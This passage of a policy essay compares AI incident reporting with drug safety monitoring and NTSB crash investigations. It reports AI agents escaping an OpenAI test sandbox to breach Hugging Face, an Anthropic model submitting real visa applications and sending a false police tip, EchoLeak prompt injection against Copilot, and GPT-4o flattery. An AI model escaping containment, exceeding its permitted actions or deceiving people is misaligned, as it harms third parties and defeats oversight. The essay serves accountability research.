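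Better forms would not solve the problem that some AI failures are patterns across many cases rather than single events. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Nobody can tell from one case whether the program malfunctioned, since it also implied a 20 per cent chance that the patient was healthy. If it gives the same 80 per cent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no single patient's report would reveal it. The same is true of bias against one group of patients, and of drift, in which a program becomes less accurate because its patients, or the links between symptoms and illnesses, have changed since its training. MAUDE's categories of malfunction, injury and death do not fit these problems.

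Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and check how performance varies between groups. These measures are monitoring rather than incident reporting, and monitoring is probably the better tool for such failures. A hiring program that slightly marks down older applicants would present the same difficulty, no matter how strict the duty to report incidents.

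Staff may also fail to report problems they notice. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors who find a triage program useless and ignore it, without considering it a malfunction. In Britain, patients and professionals can report side effects and faulty devices through the Yellow Card scheme, but in 2026 many clinicians did not know it covers AI.

### Finding a signal when most reports are missing

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, has long relied on very incomplete data. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of about 94 per cent of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Regulators still find dangerous drugs, partly because they can compare the mix of reports on different products instead of counting every case.

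Take an invented example. A regulator has 400 reports on one product, of which 40 mention liver damage. It has 10,000 reports on all other products, of which 200 mention liver damage. The proportions are 10 per cent and 2 per cent, so the ratio is 5:

(40 ÷ 400) ÷ (200 ÷ 10,000) = 5

Reviewers compare the proportion of a product's reports that mention a reaction, such as liver damage, with the same proportion for other products. They can do this without knowing how many people took the product. Underreporting doesn't change the result if it is even, because if doctors report 6 per cent of every kind of reaction to every product, both proportions stay the same. A ratio of 5 means that liver damage makes up an unusually large share of the product's reports, not that the product is five times as dangerous. Reviewers then read the reports and look for other evidence, such as studies that count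 how many patients took the drug.

Now suppose that a television programme about the product prompts 100 more people to report liver damage. Liver damage then accounts for 140 of the product's 500 reports, or 28 per cent, and the ratio rises to 14, even though the product is no more dangerous than before.

News-based AI databases would have this problem from the start, because most incidents reach them through publicity. Using the method would require thousands of reports that name the product and its version and describe events in standard terms. It would also require many routine complaints, since the comparison depends on them, but the AI Incident Database deliberately leaves out ordinary inconvenience. Analysts would have to remove duplicates and record the date of each report and what prompted it, so that they could spot a surge in reports caused by a news story.

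Even then, the method would miss a fault that every product shares, because the ratio would stay close to one. This could be a serious limitation for AI, where many products run on the same few models.

Calculating a true incident rate still requires a denominator, such as the number of times a product was used. AI has an advantage over medicine here, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers knows how many conversations the chatbot has had. Regulators could require companies to report usage for each product and version along with incidents. This would not work for models that people download and run themselves.

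### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a discriminatory hiring program, a kind of harm that the FDA's categories miss. The definition excludes near misses, and the high-risk duty does not apply to most everyday software. For AI in medical devices, the Act requires reports only of rights breaches and leaves injuries to the existing device rules. It does not require authorities to publish the reports.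 The duty on high-risk systems was due to apply from August 2026, though in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for such systems.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unless a model has deceived its developer, the incident must involve actual death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic" risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Voice-cloning scams fall far below this threshold, and California officials say the 2026 breach of Hugging Face did too. The reports are exempt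 from the state's public records law. From 2027 the public will get an anonymised annual summary, which may be too general for engineers at other companies to learn much from.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It has a similar scope but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will publish annual reports.

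According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. But the task force only later put a defence official in charge of designing a process for companies to do so. Such a demand is hard to comply with or enforce without a settled threshold and procedure.

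Three federal agencies, including the standards agency NIST, then published more precise, voluntary guidance. It covers near misses, as well as cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It excludes cases caused mainly by an outsider's malicious instructions. Companies would preserve logs, analyse causes and share information with the agencies, but not necessarily with the public. Like McGregor, Hoefer warns that candid reports could help people who sue the company.

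An episode Anthropic disclosed that month shows how much the thresholds matter. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody processed them and nobody was hurt, so the episode would probably fall outside the EU and California definitions, but it resembles what the federal guidance describes.

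Deadlines also depend on when a company notices an incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so even if its law had covered the tip, Anthropic could have taken two months to notice and still reported on time.

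## Independent investigation and the National Transportation Safety Board

The AI laws mostly leave companies to investigate why their own systems failed. After a serious transport accident in the United States, the NTSB investigates the cause. According to the aviation magazine Airways, Congress separated the agency from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine regulators as well as companies. The president nominates its five board members and the Senate confirms them.

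### How an investigation works

An investigation starts when someone notifies the NTSB of an accident and the agency's managers decide to take the case. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, investigators then gather evidence at the site and elsewhere, including maintenance records and interviews. After a plane crash, specialists at headquarters examine the flight data and cockpit voice recorders. If the event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead.

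Each investigator heads a group that covers one subject and includes people from the organisations involved, known as "parties". In aviation these are usually the FAA, the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. The NTSB has only about 400 employees and needs the parties' technical knowledge. The NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the limits on their role. The agency chooses the parties, except for the FAA, which takes part by law. The parties may send technical experts but not lawyers. They check each group's factual report for accuracy before the NTSB places it in a public file. They may also propose a cause, which the NTSB publishes, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report.

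NTSB staff draft a report that gives the "probable cause" of the accident. In major cases, the board members debate the report in public and vote on it. The agency tries to finish within 12 to 24 months. It can subpoena evidence, but it can't make anyone follow its recommendations, so its staff track recipients' progress and press them to act.

The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability. Federal law also bars the use of its accident reports in civil lawsuits for damages, so a plaintiff can't rely on the board's view of the cause. This protection is fairly narrow, because courts may still admit the investigators' factual reports under the agency's regulations, and an injured person can still sue and demand the company's own records. A similar rule for AI would therefore do little to reduce the fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes. The NTSB can subpoena evidence from companies that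 don't cooperate, and an AI investigator would need the same power.

### One death in two records

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The AI Incident Database lists the death as *Incident 4*. The entry has a one-sentence description, the names of the company and the victim, and 25 news reports. Its machine-assigned labels give "AI" as the main cause and "post-deployment" as the timing, although Uber was still developing the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) took 20 months to produce.

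Some early news reports were wrong. The first report in the database places Herzberg at a crosswalk, but there was none at that spot. The day after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported the police chief's view that Uber was probably not at fault. Citing the car's video, the chief said Herzberg had come out of the shadows and would have been hard to avoid. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

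Later reports in the entry are much better. Several describe police evidence that the operator was streaming a television show, and one relays the police's later conclusion that the crash was "entirely avoidable". In November 2019 the NTSB released over 400 pages of documents. Drawing on them, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers. A news report in the database uses the same release. News-based databases can therefore contain good information about causes, but in this case some of the best came from official investigators.

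Other details were available only from the car's log, which Uber gave to the NTSB:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
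| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Collision imminent; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded a warning and planned to slow gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact. Hard braking could not prevent this one, partly because Uber had limited automatic braking to about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road.

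Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

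The investigators also used records to check what people told them. The operator said that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no such use, and video showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Uber's records showed that the company had gone from two operators per car to one a few months earlier. Over ten months it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, but it seldom reviewed the videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos. Operators also said that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for this, but its software made no allowance for jaywalkers.

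The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. These findings are very different from the database's "AI" label. The NTSB made six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state vehicle agencies. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said it was time for the federal regulator "to live up to its stated goals". The regulator would have been less likely to reach that conclusion if it had investigated the crash itself.

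It is harder to say how much safer the investigation made Uber's cars. By December 2018, eleven months before the report, Uber had removed the braking delay, made the software keep its tracking history and put a second operator back in each car. NTSB investigators had raised safety problems with the company by then, but Uber had also commissioned internal and external reviews, so it might have made many of these changes anyway. The investigation's clearer contribution was a public account that other companies and states could learn from.

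### What investigators of AI agents would need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need to do similar work on an AI agent:

- Activity logs record the instructions the agent received, the web pages and other material it read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with times.
- System details include the exact version of the model, its training, recent changes and the settings in use. Investigators may also need access to the model itself.
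- Information about tools covers the software and accounts the agent could use, what it did with them and any errors they returned.

Public AI incident databases hold very few logs or system details because they depend on published or volunteered information. Logs may contain users' private data, and system details may be trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest that companies put redacted logs in their incident reports and keep complete ones for investigators who ask.

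Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and get Copilot to reveal confidential data. The public notices describe the flaw but leave open whether Copilot failed to tell the instructions from a real user's request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures would probably need different repairs, and only Microsoft has the logs that could show which one occurred.

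### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models, working as agents, got around the controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reported that Hugging Face detected an intruder, which was later revealed to be OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it also detected the unexpected behaviour itself.

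OpenAI then investigated its own models. By 29 July it had found that the agents had also breached other services, according to *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (Moon, 2026). On 26 August it published a technical report, which is covered in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026). The report describes the company's response, lessons for security and training, and planned repairs, which is far more than a news-based database could have gathered by itself.

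It also describes two earlier warnings. In May, agents communicated with one another in ways that OpenAI did not expect, and in early July, agents caused an outage in an internal system. Both resemble the airline near miss that preceded the crash of TWA Flight 514. If a law had required companies to report such events, outsiders might have learned of the problem before the breach.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity. This may well be true, but it resembles Volvo's claim about its brakes and would be more convincing if an outside investigator had checked it. Outside researchers can't easily do so, because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only internally.

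No law required an independent investigation. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside inquiry or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, credits the voluntary investigations with finding concrete lessons but argues that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

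### Proposals for an AI investigator

Kara makes seven recommendations, and the breach helps explain most of them. Mandatory reporting should cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and companies' internal use of their models. Governments should require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. They should also specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face identify its intruder. Kara also recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Developers should have to plan repairs, someone should check that the repairs are made, and the lessons should be shared with the whole industry.

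The last proposal goes beyond the NTSB's powers by making repairs compulsory. This would probably fix more problems, but a body that ordered repairs would be acting as a regulator and might then have to investigate its own decisions. Governments could avoid this by giving investigation and regulation to separate bodies, as they do in aviation.

In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed creating an investigation agency and requiring companies to design AI systems that support investigations, perhaps by saving a "snapshot" of the model's technical data during an incident. They left the definition of a "significant" incident for later, although it would determine the agency's workload. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted the government to investigate the root causes of major incidents after responding to them, and to share the lessons across sectors.

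### Would it work for AI?

An AI investigator would depend heavily on the company under investigation, as the NTSB does. Uber supplied the Tempe log and the playback that investigators used to interpret it, and RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended strengthening the party system for aviation accidents. Investigators can reduce this dependence by comparing sources. In Tempe, Volvo's equipment had separately recorded some of the same data as Uber's, and the two matched. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, AI investigators could compare the victim's logs with the developer's. This would be much harder for a failure that left no trace outside the developer's systems, and only the developer is likely to have records of how it trained the model.

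The number of cases would also be a problem. The NTSB's pages give its yearly caseload as about 1,260 in one place and 2,500 in another, whereas AI companies have reportedly logged tens of thousands of agent incidents. An AI agency could investigate only a tiny fraction of them, but that would be enough if it chose well, because one investigation can produce advice for many organisations. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked the association of vehicle agencies to tell every state about it. But a few detailed investigations can't show how common a failure is, so they would not replace incident reports.

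AI companies may delete evidence of an incident before anyone asks for it. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed with some customers to store nothing. If an incident takes two months to come to light, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police did, a 30-day log could already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it means storing more private information about people who have done nothing wrong.

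Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what an AI agent did. The same instructions can produce different actions, websites change, and developers replace their models. Saving the model version and settings would help, but investigators may not need to reproduce the actions exactly. The NTSB, for example, reconstructed the Tempe crash mainly from recordings. With access to the right model, an AI investigator could run a similar situation hundreds of times and count the failures, which nobody can do with a plane crash.

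Explaining the failures would be harder. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Even the developer is sometimes unsure what caused a failure. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. In some AI cases, investigators would probably have to settle for a list of likely contributing factors.

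A cause found in one AI model may not apply to another. Aircraft of the same type share a design, so a faulty part in one is a good reason to inspect the rest, but developers train their models differently. The details of how Uber's software classified Herzberg would have been of limited use to a company with different software. Findings about lone operators, unwatched videos and disabled brakes apply much more widely. The same is probably true of AI agents, which Kara notes have broken out of test environments and into several outside companies in recent months. Investigators may never fully explain why a particular model did this, but they could find out why the controls failed and whether the company had missed earlier warnings.
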